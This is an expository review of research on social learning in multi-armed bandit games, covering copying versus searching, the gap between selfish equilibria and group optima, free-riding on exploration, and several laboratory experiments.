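The first term in each formula is the payoff from average arms. The second is the extra payoff expected from a particular arm, which shrinks over time because the arm's payoff may change. The formulas for searching and observing use R − 1 instead of R because the player earns nothing this round. Observing has one more factor of (1 − p) than searching because the information is already a round old.

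Suppose 20 rounds are left, the player's best arm paid 5 last round, and the arms that the programs used last round paid 10 on average. A search that looks at one arm finds 1.68 on average, and a search that looks at ten finds 9.63. The formulas give these expected totals:

| Move | Payoffs change with probability 0.1 | Payoffs change with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the known arm | 59.8 | 46.7 |
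| Search one arm | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Search ten arms | 93.8 | 63.3 |
| Observe | 90.2 | 58.2 |

A player should observe if a search covers only one arm, but search if it covers ten. Searching is better in the ten-arm case even though the observed arm paid slightly more on average, because the observed payoff is one round old and may already have changed.

The benchmark was a solo strategy that knew the average payoffs and the rate of change, and made whichever of searching and exploiting had the higher value in each round. Yoshida and colleagues say there is a "swarm intelligence effect" if people who can observe earn more than this. They ran four conditions:

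| Condition | Arms per search | Chance of change per round | Participants' average payoff per round | Compared with the solo strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 8.0 | Higher |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 11.1 | Lower |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 5.2 | Higher |
| D | 10 | 0.2 | 6.7 | Lower |

Participants beat the solo strategy only when a search covered a single arm. They scored higher in B and D than in A and C, but a solo player could also earn more in B and D. The results fit the calculations, in which observing was far better than searching in A and C, about equally good in B, and worse in D.

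The solo strategy is weaker than it sounds, because the formulas assume that a player who learns a new arm will use it until the end of the game, however bad it is. They therefore leave out the main advantage of searching when payoffs vary widely, which is that the player can discard bad finds. In conditions A and C, the solo strategy accepts almost any arm that pays more than average. Yet the programs in condition A that only searched did best when they kept searching until they found an arm that paid more than about 4.

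Participants would probably also have beaten a better solo player, one who searches until an arm yields at least 5 points and resumes searching when it yields less. That player would average roughly 5.5 points per round in A and 3.4 in C, whereas participants earned 8.0 and 5.2.

Their lower scores in B and D don't show that observing was useless there, because the solo strategy knew the rate of change and the average payoffs, which participants had to work out as they played. Measuring how much observing helped or hurt in those conditions would require a group of people who could only search. The prizes also complicate the comparison. Participants won a 300-yen card for each game in which they finished in the top 20 of the 121 players, so someone in 30th place had reason to gamble rather than maximise their average payoff.

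Differences between participants are only weak evidence that copying helped. In every condition, people who spent more of their moves learning earned less, as in the tournament. People who did a larger share of their learning by observing earned significantly more only in condition C. There, the regression predicts that a player who learned only by observing would earn 3 points more per round than one who never learned that way.

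The programs could not observe the participants, so the experiment measures only how much copying helps the person who does it. Twelve of the 120 programs never observed others, and the rest searched at least a tenth of the times they learned, so even a participant who copied all game had searchers to copy.

In *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (2015), Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues had participants play a game about designing arrowheads. Participants could copy five people who had earlier learned alone, a deliberate choice which ensured that there were always some pure searchers to copy. Mesoudi and colleagues note that in several earlier experiments people copied less than would have maximised their own payoffs. Copying too little is a mistake when the people being copied will search anyway, but in a live group it could raise the average payoff by keeping more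 people searching.

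## How much copying is stable and how much is best for the group

In a live group, more copying by one member leaves the others with less to copy. Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, calculated how much copying is stable in such a group and how much earns the group the most. Unless copying is too unreliable to be worth trying, both amounts are above zero and the stable amount is higher. In a later paper, Nakayama and colleagues had groups of three students play the game to see how much people copy when they are paid for what the group earns.

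### A group looking for one good arm

The bandit has one good arm, which pays 1, and an unlimited number of bad arms, which pay 0. In each turn, one randomly chosen player out of N acts. A player who knows the good arm pulls it and earns 1. A player who doesn't know it spends the turn trying to find it, by copying with probability r or by searching with probability 1 − r.

A search succeeds with probability q_I. An attempt to copy succeeds with probability q_O if somebody in the group knows the good arm, and always fails if nobody does. At the end of the turn, the good arm turns bad with probability q_C/N and another arm becomes good. Everyone who knew the old arm then has to start again.

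Searching and copying each take one turn, as in the tournament, so copying is attractive only because it can succeed more often. The assumption that q_O is larger than q_I represents the filtering that made copying work in the tournament.

A player's strategy is a single number, r. The player uses the same r after ten failed attempts as after one, and cannot see whether anybody knows the good arm. The payoff is the long-run share of turns on which the player earns, which equals the chance that the player knows the good arm at any moment.

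In the original model, copying fails when nobody knows the arm, which keeps the mathematics solvable. Nakayama and colleagues also simulated a version in which the chance of copying successfully rises with the share of players who know the arm. This version behaved much as the original would with a lower q_O.

### The payoff function

Let r be one player's copying probability and r̄ the average copying probability of the others. Let c = q_C/(1 − q_C/N), which is slightly more than q_C because the arm can change in the same turn that a player finds it. The player's payoff is:

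w = [q_I + (q_O − q_I)r − q_O r Z] / [c + q_I + (q_O − q_I)r]

where Z = c / (c + q_I[(1 − r) + (N − 1)(1 − r̄)])

Z is the share of time in which nobody knows the good arm. Mori, Nakayama and Hisakado (2016) derived it in *Phase transition of social learning collectives and "Echo chamber"* for a group whose members all copy equally often. The square bracket in the formula for Z adds up everyone's searching. Only a search can end a period in which nobody knows the good arm, so Z rises when anyone searches less.

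The rest of the formula follows because, over a long game, a player must find the good arm as often as they lose it. They lose it at a rate of c × w. They lack it for a share 1 − w of the time, and each attempt to find it would succeed with probability q_I + (q_O − q_I)r if there were always somebody to copy. Subtracting q_O r Z accounts for the copying attempts that fail because nobody knows the arm. Setting gains equal to losses and solving for w gives the formula.

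A player who only searches has r = 0 and earns q_I/(c + q_I), whatever the others do. This is the constant payoff of Rogers' individual learners. The payoff of a player who copies depends on the others through Z.

### When any copying pays

Suppose everyone else only searches. A player who doesn't know the good arm can search, which succeeds with probability q_I, or copy, which succeeds with probability q_O if another player knows the arm. The probability that another player knows it, given that this player doesn't, is (N − 1)q_I/(c + N q_I). Copying is therefore more likely to succeed than searching when q_O(N − 1) > c + N q_I. Nakayama and colleagues write this condition as N(q_O − q_I) > c + q_O.

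If the condition fails, the equilibrium and the optimum are both pure search. The condition fails when the group is small, search is nearly as reliable as copying, or the arm changes too often.

The same condition settles both questions because the first player to copy harms nobody. The other players are all searching, and a searcher's payoff doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Players' interests conflict only when one player's switch from searching to copying removes a potential source of information for others who also want to copy.

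In the experiment, N was 3, q_I was 0.1, q_O was 0.8 and q_C was 0.2. The good arm therefore changed once every 15 turns on average, or about every five turns per player, and c is 0.214. If all three players search, there is a 39 per cent chance that a player who doesn't know the good arm is playing with someone who does. Copying then succeeds 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for searching. With the other settings unchanged, copying would stop being worthwhile only if searches succeeded at least 46 per cent of the time.

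Even against two pure searchers, though, a player who always copies earns less (0.381) than one who copies 56 per cent of the time (0.400). Once the good arm changes, every attempt to copy fails until somebody finds the new one, so failures come in runs. A player who sometimes searches shortens these runs.

### Why mixing avoids Rogers' result

Nakayama and colleagues first considered players who either always search or always copy, and reproduced Rogers' result that copying need not raise the average payoff. The two types earn the same when the number of searchers is (c + q_O)/(q_O − q_I), regardless of group size. In one of their examples, with ten players and a search success rate of 0.3, this happens with about two searchers and eight copiers. Each player then earns 0.595, the same as if everyone searched.

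If every player can mix searching and copying, the same ten-player group settles at a copying probability of about 0.71, and each player earns 0.637. The group earns the most if every player copies with probability 0.48, which gives each player 0.666. Mixing helps because the players who search also copy, which meets Boyd and Richerson's condition for avoiding Rogers' result.

### Why players copy more than is best for the group

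In the three-player game, the collective optimum is a copying probability of 0.23 and the Nash equilibrium is 0.34. The formula gives these payoffs when all three players use the same probability:

| Copying probability | Time in which nobody knows the arm | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure search) | 42% | 0.318 |
| 0.10 | 44% | 0.350 |
| 0.23 (collective optimum) | 48% | 0.363 |
| 0.34 (Nash equilibrium) | 52% | 0.356 |
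| 0.52 | 60% | 0.318 |
| 0.75 | 74% | 0.215 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

A little copying raises everyone's payoff because knowledge of the good arm spreads faster. But with more copying, the group takes longer to find the good arm whenever it changes. When nobody in a group of three knows the good arm, somebody finds it after about 10 turns if all three only search, 13 turns if each copies with probability 0.23, 40 turns if that probability is 0.75, and never if they always copy. When the probability of copying is above 0.52, the group does worse than if nobody could copy.

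The optimum isn't stable, because each player can gain by copying more. Suppose two players keep their copying probability at 0.23. The third does best by raising its probability to about 0.42, which increases its payoff from 0.363 to 0.370. The other two fall to 0.355 each, so together they lose about 0.016 while the third gains 0.007. The third player gets the whole benefit of learning faster when somebody knows the arm, but all three lose when the group goes longer without anyone knowing it.

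If all three players copied with probability 0.42, each would earn only 0.343 and would do better to copy less, so copying doesn't rise without limit. When all three copy with probability 0.34, each earns 0.356 and none would gain by copying more or less. If one player alone cut back to 0.23, the other two would each earn 0.363, but that player would earn 0.353.

Selfish play lowers the payoff only slightly in this game. The equilibrium payoff is 2 per cent below the optimum, and the group still gets about 84 per cent of what it could gain from copying. The loss grows with group size. With ten players and the other settings unchanged, the optimal copying probability is 0.44, which gives a payoff of 0.51, while the equilibrium probability is 0.72, which gives 0.45. In *Phase transitive behavior of social learning collectives in restless multi-armed bandit game*, Mori and Nakayama used a more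 slowly changing arm and found that the equilibrium payoff falls more than 10 per cent below the optimum once the group has about 14 members.

Mori and colleagues show, however, that the best copying probability rises with the number of players. It approaches 1 in a very large group, where the players together still search many times even if they search in only a small share of their attempts.

Their model also allows several good arms, so a group may still know one after another goes bad. Heavy copying can remove this protection, because players are most likely to copy an arm that many others already know. In their simulations, groups of 10 to 50 players that copied too much knew less than one good arm on average. When the arm they shared went bad, they knew no other good one.

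Other models and experiments also suggest that a moderate amount of copying is best. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) simulated foragers that move towards others who have found a target. The group was most efficient when foragers responded to discoveries within an intermediate distance. In the experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), participants saw raw data as well as each other's opinions, and imitation improved their performance. The paper argues from logic, not from its experimental results, that imitation would become harmful if everyone ignored the data.

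### How players could reach each point

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if players can find it. Nakayama and colleagues studied several ways players might adjust their copying over time.

In the simplest model, each player knows how much the others copy on average and gradually moves towards the best reply. Nakayama and colleagues proved that the players end up at the equilibrium wherever they start. A player should copy less when the others copy more, so moving towards the best reply corrects too much or too little copying in the group.

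Whether copying settles at a stable level can depend on how much players adjust at each step. Suppose three players start with pure search and all move fully to their best reply each time. Their copying probability goes from 0 to 0.56, then to 0.19, 0.44, 0.27 and 0.39, approaching 0.34. In a group of ten, the same jumps would overshoot and never settle. Nakayama and colleagues' proof for step-by-step adjustment therefore requires small steps.

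Real players rarely know how much others copy. In a second version, each player changes its copying probability in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Nakayama and colleagues proved that the players return to the equilibrium after a small disturbance, and their numerical tests suggest that players also reach it from other starting points.

Mori and Nakayama simulated a version that needs even less information. One at a time, the three agents changed their copying probability by 0.01, continuing in the same direction if their recent payoff was higher than their earlier one and reversing if it was lower. The agents reached the equilibrium and fluctuated around it. However, each comparison used a million rounds, far more than any person could play.

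To reach the optimum, players must take account of the harm they do to each other. Under Nakayama and colleagues' cooperative rule, each player chooses its copying probability as if everyone else would match any increase it makes. This makes copying less attractive, because the player counts the loss from having fewer searchers. Nakayama and colleagues proved that players who gradually follow this rule always reach the optimum.

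The rule requires a player to know the payoff function, or at least to estimate how others' copying affects its own payoff. A group that can talk can instead agree on how much everyone should copy, which is easier.

### Eleven groups of three students

Nakayama and colleagues ran their experiment in 2017 at Kitasato and Hirosaki universities in Japan. The participants were 32 men and one woman, with an average age of 20, in eleven groups of three whose members knew each other. Each group earned 3 yen for every coin its members collected, and each person took home between 2,000 and 3,000 yen. Paying by group total was meant to give members a reason to cooperate, so the predicted copying probability was 0.23.

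Each group played three 30-minute rounds, in which a player took about 260 to 320 actions. Players who didn't know the good arm could press "Search!" or "Cheat!", the button for copying. The players sat apart and could not talk during a round, but in the two ten-minute breaks they could discuss how to collect more coins.

| Round | Mean copying probability | Median | Bayesian estimate (95% interval) | Mean payoff |
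|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 (0.28 to 0.41) | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.30) | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 (0.20 to 0.31) | 0.37 |

The Bayesian estimates come from a model that allows for differences between groups. In rounds two and three, their intervals include the optimum of 0.23 and exclude the equilibrium of 0.34. Nakayama and colleagues conclude that the participants became more cooperative as the experiment went on.

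The medians support this conclusion better than the means do. In the last two rounds, the mean copying probability was closer to the equilibrium than to the optimum, because some people copied much more than the typical participant. The Bayesian model gives such people little weight, which makes sense for describing a typical player. But a group's payoff depends on how much its members search in total, which heavy copiers reduce.

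The paper's figures for how much people differed are also inconsistent. It gives a standard deviation of 0.08 for round two, but a standard error of 0.05 among 33 people implies a standard deviation of about 0.29. The larger value fits better with a mean 0.08 above the median.

The experiment also does not show that paying for group success made people copy less. The pay was the same in all three rounds, so it cannot explain why copying fell after the first. Either the discussion during the breaks or practice could explain the drop, and the design does not allow us to separate the two. Copying in round one was close to the selfish equilibrium, but the players were new to the game, so the match may be a coincidence.

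To measure the effect of pay, the experiment would have needed other groups whose members kept only their own earnings, which Nakayama and colleagues suggest as a next step. They don't say how each group divided its money. If members received 3 yen for each coin they had collected themselves, the group's total pay would still have been proportional to its coins, but nobody would have had a financial reason to hold back from copying.

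The participants knew each other and could meet again outside the laboratory, which may have encouraged restraint whatever the pay. The label "Cheat!" may also have discouraged copying. The experiment had only eleven groups, nearly all of them male, so it is weak evidence of how widely the result would hold.

### Could the students have found the optimum?

The payoff curve is nearly flat around the optimum. When all players copy with the same probability, any value between 0.15 and 0.30 gives them at least 98 per cent of the maximum payoff. If the whole group moved from the equilibrium to the optimum, each player would gain about 13 yen per round.

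Players could hardly have noticed such a difference. The standard errors imply that individual payoffs within a round had a standard deviation of about 0.06, roughly eight times the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum. If the students did find the optimum, they probably did so by reasoning about the game together rather than from their earnings. Changes in payoff between rounds also don't match the changes in copying. The average payoff was lowest in round three, when people copied almost as much as in round two.

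In all three rounds, the average payoff was higher than 0.363, the maximum in the model when everyone copies with the same fixed probability. One likely reason is that people don't copy at random. After several failed attempts to copy, a player can infer that probably nobody knows the arm and start searching. If players could always tell whether somebody knew the arm, and copied only when somebody did, the group would earn about 0.50, well above the students' 0.37 to 0.42.

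This weakens the case that the students played optimally. The value of 0.23 is best only for players who ignore their recent experience. In the ideal group just described, about 16 per cent of the attempts to find the arm would be copies. A copying rate near 0.23 could therefore come from players who mix at random in the best proportion, or from players who time their copying fairly well. How often people copied after a run of failures would distinguish these better than the overall rate does.

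The game's payoffs also differed from the model's. A player who found the good arm received one, two or three coins per pull, with the amount set at random when the player found it. Nakayama and colleagues added this to make the game more interesting. A player with a one-coin arm could press "Search!" or "Cheat!" again in the hope of a better value, which was often worthwhile because it cost one coin and could add one or two coins to each of the next few pulls. The model has no such moves, so the strategy that collects the most coins may not be the one that maximises the time a player spends knowing the good arm.

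### What changes when people keep their own earnings

Two experiments with other tasks compared individual with collective pay. Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024), in *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, had 160 people search a virtual courtyard for coins in groups of four. In half the groups, people were paid according to their group's success, and in the other half according to their own. Players could search for new patches of coins or run to a patch where they saw someone digging.

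When the coins were in a few rich patches, people paid individually were more likely to set off towards a successful player. There was weaker evidence that they also joined more of the patches they saw. As the model predicts, individuals who more often joined others' patches collected more coins, but groups did better when fewer players crowded onto the same patch.

Group pay helped mainly after practice. When people played the rich-patch version for a second time in a row, those with group pay collected about 15 more coins per round than those with individual pay. In the first round of the experiment, there was no clear difference.

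Copying does more direct harm in this game than in the bandit. A patch holds a fixed number of coins, so a player who joins it takes coins the finder could have had. In Nakayama and colleagues' game, any number of players can use the good arm without reducing what it pays, so copying hurts others only by reducing search. The courtyard experiment therefore supports the general prediction that people copy more when they keep their own earnings, but the size of the effect may be different in the bandit.

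*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 141 people, in groups of four to eight, guessed where places were on a map of London and could change their guesses after seeing their group's average. People did not compete for coins, but accurate answers earned entries in a prize draw. When the prize depended on each person's own accuracy, people moved towards the average, and the group's combined answer became less accurate. When the prize depended on the group's accuracy, seeing the average had no such effect.

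Participants in this task had no arms to search, so each person contributed an independent guess. Moving towards the average can make one person's answer more accurate while leaving the group with less independent information. As in the bandit game, people paid only for their own results have no reason to consider the group's loss.

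## Free-riding on other people's exploration

In the three-player model, people copy with the same probability whatever has just happened to them. Economists have studied a similar conflict among players who respond to what they learn and stop exploring when an arm looks bad enough. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, gave several players the same two-armed bandit and let them learn from each other's results. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed a simpler version in which they could calculate exactly how much exploration the group loses when each player is tempted to leave it to the others.

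### When to give up on a risky arm

In this version, each player has a safe arm with a known payoff and a risky arm that may be good or bad. A good risky arm pays a lump sum at random times and earns more than the safe arm on average, while a bad one never pays. The players' risky arms are either all good or all bad, and players see each other's choices and payoffs.

The first success by any player proves that the risky arm is good. Until then, every minute of exploring lowers the players' belief, which is the probability they give to the arm being good. They have to decide how far this belief should fall before they stop exploring.

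Suppose the safe arm pays 10 coins a minute, and a good risky arm pays 200 coins once every ten minutes on average, or 20 coins a minute. The game ends at a random moment, after ten minutes on average, which affects choices the same way discounting future payoffs would.

A short-sighted player compares only what the two arms pay now. At belief p, the risky arm pays 20p coins a minute on average, so this player stops exploring when p falls below 1/2.

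A far-sighted player also considers what a success would reveal. Each minute on the risky arm costs 10 − 20p coins in lost pay and has about a p/10 chance of producing a success. After a success, the player can expect ten more minutes at 20 coins a minute instead of 10, a gain of 100 coins. The information is therefore worth about 10p coins a minute. A lone player should stop when the belief p falls to 1/3, where 10 − 20p = 10p.

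A success is worth 100 coins to each of the two players. If they want to maximise their joint earnings, they should value the information at 20p coins a minute and continue until the belief falls to 1/4.

Keller and colleagues give the general formula. N cooperating players should stop at a belief of

p = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

where s is the pay of the safe arm, g is the average pay of a good risky arm, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good arm produces successes. In the example, g = 2s and μ = 1, so the formula reduces to 1/(N + 2).

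### Why selfish players stop too early

At a belief of 0.3, a minute of exploring costs 4 coins and produces information worth 3 coins to the explorer and 3 to the partner. The pair would gain from it, but the explorer would lose, so a selfish player stops. In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, exploration ends when the belief falls to 1/3, the same point at which a lone player would stop, however many players there are.

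If the players start with a belief of 1/2 that the risky arm is good, that belief falls to 1/3 after a combined 6.9 minutes of exploring without a success, and to 1/4 after 11 minutes. When the risky arm is good and the game lasts long enough, a selfish pair gives up on it half the time, and a cooperating pair a third of the time.

Selfish players also explore too slowly before they stop. At a belief of 0.4, a lone player would spend all their time on the risky arm. Two players who can divide their time between the arms would each spend only about 14 per cent of it on the risky one, because each would rather watch the other explore. The pair therefore learns more slowly than one person would alone.

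The formulas give these expected earnings for a game that starts at a belief of 1/2:

| Players | Belief at which they stop | Coins per player |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted player | 1/2 | 100.0 |
| Lone far-sighted player | 1/3 | 112.5 |
| Selfish pair | 1/3 | 114.7 |
| Cooperating pair | 1/4 | 119.2 |

The selfish pair gets only about a third of what cooperation would add, but each still earns more than they would alone. Keller and colleagues prove that no player can earn less in equilibrium than a lone player would, because seeing a partner's results doesn't reduce a player's payoff and the player can always ignore them.

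Players can do better by taking turns. If one player did all the exploring at low beliefs while the other watched, the watcher would have better prospects and so, in this model, would be willing to explore alone slightly earlier on. The first player would then do better to wait, so the two must swap roles at least once. The more evenly they share the exploring, the more they earn. If they swap infinitely often, in ever shorter turns, they can come close to the right total amount of exploring, but they still explore too slowly.

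These results assume that choices depend only on the current belief. Hörner, Klein and Rady later showed that the best equilibrium is simpler if players can also respond to how others have behaved. In that equilibrium, everyone explores full-time until the belief reaches the lone player's cut-off, and then everyone stops. In the example, this would earn each player 117.7 coins.

### When others' reactions encourage exploring

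Bolton and Harris found that the prospect of others exploring later can also make a player explore more now. If a good result makes the others more optimistic, they will explore more, and the first player will learn from them. This is called the encouragement effect.

The encouragement effect doesn't occur when a single success proves that an arm is good, because a player who has had a success has nothing left to learn from others. It returns in the model of Keller and Rady (2010), where a bad arm sometimes pays too, so a single success leaves some doubt. The equilibria in that model are still inefficient.

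Players can also free-ride when they see only each other's choices. Narayanan (2022), in *Social learning via actions in bandit environments*, studied equilibria in which each player pulls the risky arm until a set time and then stops unless it has paid off. A player who continues past that time reveals that the arm has paid off, and the others return to it. If everyone starts with the same belief, each player explores less than they would alone. If beliefs differ, some players may explore more, because stopping early would discourage a more optimistic player whose results they still hope to use.

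### Pairs and threes in the laboratory

In an early test with two players and two periods, *Be My Guinea Pig* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2009) made the risky arm cheaper for one player to try, so that it was clear which player should go first. When only one player pulled the risky arm in the first period, it was the predicted player at least 96 per cent of the time. Players undervalued information, but they understood which of them should wait.

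Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested the full model, in which nothing determines who should explore. They recruited 100 people in Sydney and put them in 40 groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. The risky arm had a 1/2 chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average. Each group played six games, and each person was paid what they earned in one of them.

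In half the groups, the risky arm was either good for every member or bad for every member, so one person's results were useful to the rest. In the other half, the computer decided separately for each person whether the arm was good. These players could also see each other's choices and payoffs, but could not learn anything about their own arms from them.

People explored less when their partners' results were useful. This alone doesn't show free-riding, because a pair that shares its results becomes pessimistic twice as fast. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared players with the same beliefs. With the experiment's payoffs, a lone player should stop exploring when their belief falls to 0.23. Between 0.23 and about 0.35, a lone player should always explore, but in the turn-taking equilibria at least one member of the group free-rides.

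| | Pairs, useful results | Pairs, useless results | Threes, useful results | Threes, useless results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time spent exploring at higher beliefs | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Time with exactly one explorer | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches between arms, per player per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

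The first row is good evidence of free-riding. The second row complicates it, because players also held back from exploring at higher beliefs, where in theory everyone should explore regardless of what the others do. In pairs, exploration fell more sharply between the two ranges when results were useful, as the theory predicts, but this did not happen in groups of three. People evidently left some of the exploring to their partners, but they did not time this as precisely as they would in theory.

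Hoelzemann and Klein call a player who explores while nobody else does a "lonely pioneer". Pairs whose results were useful to each other had a lonely pioneer 63 per cent of the time before the first success. Members of these pairs explored about 59 per cent of the time overall, so if they had chosen independently, exactly one of them would have been exploring about 48 per cent of the time. The higher figure suggests that they responded to each other, and their frequent switching points to turn-taking rather than settled roles. Players whose partners' results were useless mostly explored for a while, then stopped for good.

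This pattern is closer to the turn-taking equilibria than to the equilibrium in which everybody explores and then stops together, which is simpler and slightly more profitable. Eye-tracking data support the explanation that people watched their partners to learn. In pairs, 39 per cent of glances at the payoff displays were at the partner's display when the partner's results were useful, compared with 14 per cent when they were not.

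However, players kept exploring for longer than the theory predicts for selfish players, and so produced more information. In the few games where beliefs fell below 0.23, pairs with useful results still explored about half the time. This was probably not generosity, since players whose results helped nobody explored even more. Brütt (2025) notes in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* that a test by Kwon also found groups exploring at more pessimistic beliefs than the theory predicts.

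Despite the free-riding, people earned 20 per cent more in pairs and 45 per cent more in threes when their partners' results were useful. The difference for pairs narrowly missed significance at the 5 per cent level. The groups being compared played with the same random draws, which makes the comparison fair. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because there were only six sets of draws and a single lump sum was worth more than the average payoff for a whole game.

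### Does it help to coordinate the search?

People might explore badly together because their interests conflict, or because they fail to coordinate. Grosse and Kirchkamp (2009), in *Learning from the Experiments of Others*, tested coordination in a game without a conflict of interest. One of two arms paid off 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and players did not know which was which. In one version, two people each chose an arm in each of three rounds and saw both results. In the other, one person made both choices. The players, 94 students from the University of Jena, played the game 30 times.

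This game has no safe arm. The two success rates add up to 100 per cent, so a failure on one arm is as informative as a success on the other. A player learns just as much from the arm that currently looks better as from the other, and so can explore without giving up expected reward and has no reason to leave exploration to somebody else.

Coordination could still help people who use a crude rule, such as choosing the arm with more successes so far. If two players using this rule try the same arm first and both fail, the count is still tied at zero, so they ignore the evidence against that arm. Two such players would average 1.72 successes each over the three rounds. If they agreed to try different arms whenever the count was tied, they would average 1.80, as much as perfect players.

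In the experiment, pairs averaged 1.75 successes per person, and people who made both choices averaged 1.71 per choice. The difference was not significant. One reason is that most people did better than the crude rule, choosing the best arm given the evidence in about 85 to 90 per cent of the later rounds. Another is that people who made both choices did not use their advantage. They tried different arms in the first round only 48.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin.

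Pairs also had an advantage, because the two people rarely made the same mistake at once. Both choices were wrong in about 1 per cent of later rounds for pairs, compared with 3.4 per cent when one person made both.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about coordination when exploring means giving up a sure payoff. In a game with a safe arm, a person who controlled both choices would receive the whole benefit of exploring and should keep exploring until the cooperating pair's cut-off. Running Grosse and Kirchkamp's two versions with a safe arm would directly measure how much free-riding reduces payoffs.

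### Thirty arms and groups of five

Toyokawa and colleagues studied a game closer to an ordinary bandit, in which people choose among many unknown arms and none is known to be safe. The game had 30 arms in six grades, with one arm in the top grade, two in the next, and eleven in the lowest. Each step up in grade added 15 points to the average payoff. The arms never changed, and each of the 194 students was paid for their own points.

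The researchers scored each choice from 1 to 6 by the grade of the arm, so luck in the payoffs did not affect the score. Over 100 rounds, the 140 people in groups of five averaged 397.3, and the 54 people playing alone averaged 321.7. Choosing at random would score about 233, and always choosing the best arm would score 600. The difference between groups and solo players was highly significant in an analysis that accounted for group members influencing each other. Judging from the scores, group members earned about 10 per cent more money, a smaller advantage than in score because even poor arms paid something.

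People in groups explored less than people playing alone. As the game went on, group members increasingly divided into producers, who explored in most rounds, and scroungers, who hardly explored. Within groups, people who explored more earned less (correlation −0.52).

This looks like scroungers living off producers, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that groups did better. The measure of exploration counts only choices other than a player's highest-earning arm so far, so someone who found a good arm alone in round five and stayed on it would count as a scrounger.

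The correlation is also hard to interpret. Exploring usually lowers earnings because it means pulling worse arms, and people who have not found a good arm have more reason to keep exploring. Either effect would produce a negative correlation even among people playing alone, who have nobody to scrounge from. In Rogers' model, searchers end up earning as much as imitators, but the heavy explorers in this experiment earned less than the others. They were therefore either exploring more than was good for them or still looking for an arm that others had already found.

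Checking whether low explorers moved to arms that others had tried first would show more directly who depended on whom.

### Why star ratings lowered late scores

In 14 of the 28 groups, players saw only how many members had chosen each arm in the previous round. In the other 14, they could also rate the arm they had just used from 1 to 5, and everybody saw the average ratings. Rating was optional and did not affect pay.

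Over the last 20 rounds, groups without ratings averaged a grade of 5.10 per choice, and groups with ratings averaged 4.49. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the difference over the whole game was not (p = 0.11). The evidence that ratings hurt performance is therefore much weaker than the evidence that groups beat solo players.

Groups with ratings explored too much. Toyokawa and colleagues found that when members gave more ratings, people explored more in the next round, and people who had just explored were more likely to give a rating. This loop kept players switching arms when they would have done better to settle on one. Among the 14 groups, those that gave more ratings had lower scores.

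The ratings were also poor evidence of an arm's quality. Their correlation with its true grade was 0.22, while the number of people choosing the arm had a correlation of 0.45. Players used the scale differently, and 20 of the 70 gave ratings that were either not reliably related to the payoffs they had received or inversely related to them. Toyokawa and colleagues suspect that these players were trying to get others to explore. But only three of them clearly rated bad arms as good or good arms as bad, so many of the rest may have been careless or given too few ratings to show a pattern.

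Even honest ratings would have had limited value if people rated their latest payoff. Payoffs from a single arm varied over a range of 150 points, while neighbouring grades differed by 15 points on average. If a player picks arms at random, the correlation between one payoff and the arm's grade is only about 0.44. A choice, by contrast, can reflect everything the player has learned about an arm over many rounds, which may explain why counts of choices were about as informative as seeing somebody's payoff.

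Shoppers who write online reviews have little to gain from sending strangers to a bad product, whereas players in this game could hope to learn from the people they misled.

### How free-riders can still beat solo players

Hoelzemann and Klein found that people left exploring to their partners, while Toyokawa and colleagues found that groups did well. These results are compatible because a group whose members free-ride earns less than it could, but may still earn more than the same people would alone, as the selfish pair in the worked example does.

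With the payoffs in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, the theory predicts that pairs who take turns get a little over 70 per cent of the gain available from cooperating, and groups of three get 61 to 65 per cent. The larger groups lose a larger share of that gain to free-riding, but each member still earns more than in a pair.

People in a group can also explore less without free-riding. A person alone needs 30 rounds to try all 30 arms once, while five people who split the arms need only six each. Even in a perfectly cooperative group, then, each person would explore less than a solo player. Toyokawa and colleagues' comparison does not separate sharing the work from shirking, which is why Hoelzemann and Klein's comparison at equal beliefs is useful. Toyokawa and colleagues did have a proper comparison group of solo players, though, so they can show more directly that being in a group helped.

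Two features of the 30-armed game probably also limited the damage from free-riding. There was no safe arm, so everyone had to try unknown arms at the start, and even the players who explored least produced some information. The arms also never changed, so one person's discovery could benefit the whole group until the end of the game. In a restless bandit, someone has to explore again each time the good arm changes.

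Nobody has calculated the best possible score for a group in the 30-armed game, so it is unclear how much free-riding lowered scores. By the last 20 rounds, groups without ratings were choosing arms with an average grade of 5.10 out of 6. Most of their shortfall must have come earlier, while they were still searching, and some of it was unavoidable.

### Paying people for the group's success

If people explore too little because others receive part of the benefit, paying them for the group's success should help. In the three-player cooperative experiment, everyone worked for a group total, so the experiment could not measure the effect of group pay. Brütt also gave all participants a shared reward, but varied what they could see and whether they worked on the same project.

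In one experiment, two people each chose how much costly effort to put into a project of unknown quality, in two stages. If either succeeded, both received the full prize. Each person could therefore free-ride on both the information from a partner's effort and the prize it might win. In theory, partners on a joint project free-ride more when they can see each other's effort. If one tries hard and fails, the other concludes that the project is probably bad and gives up, so each has a reason to hold back at first.

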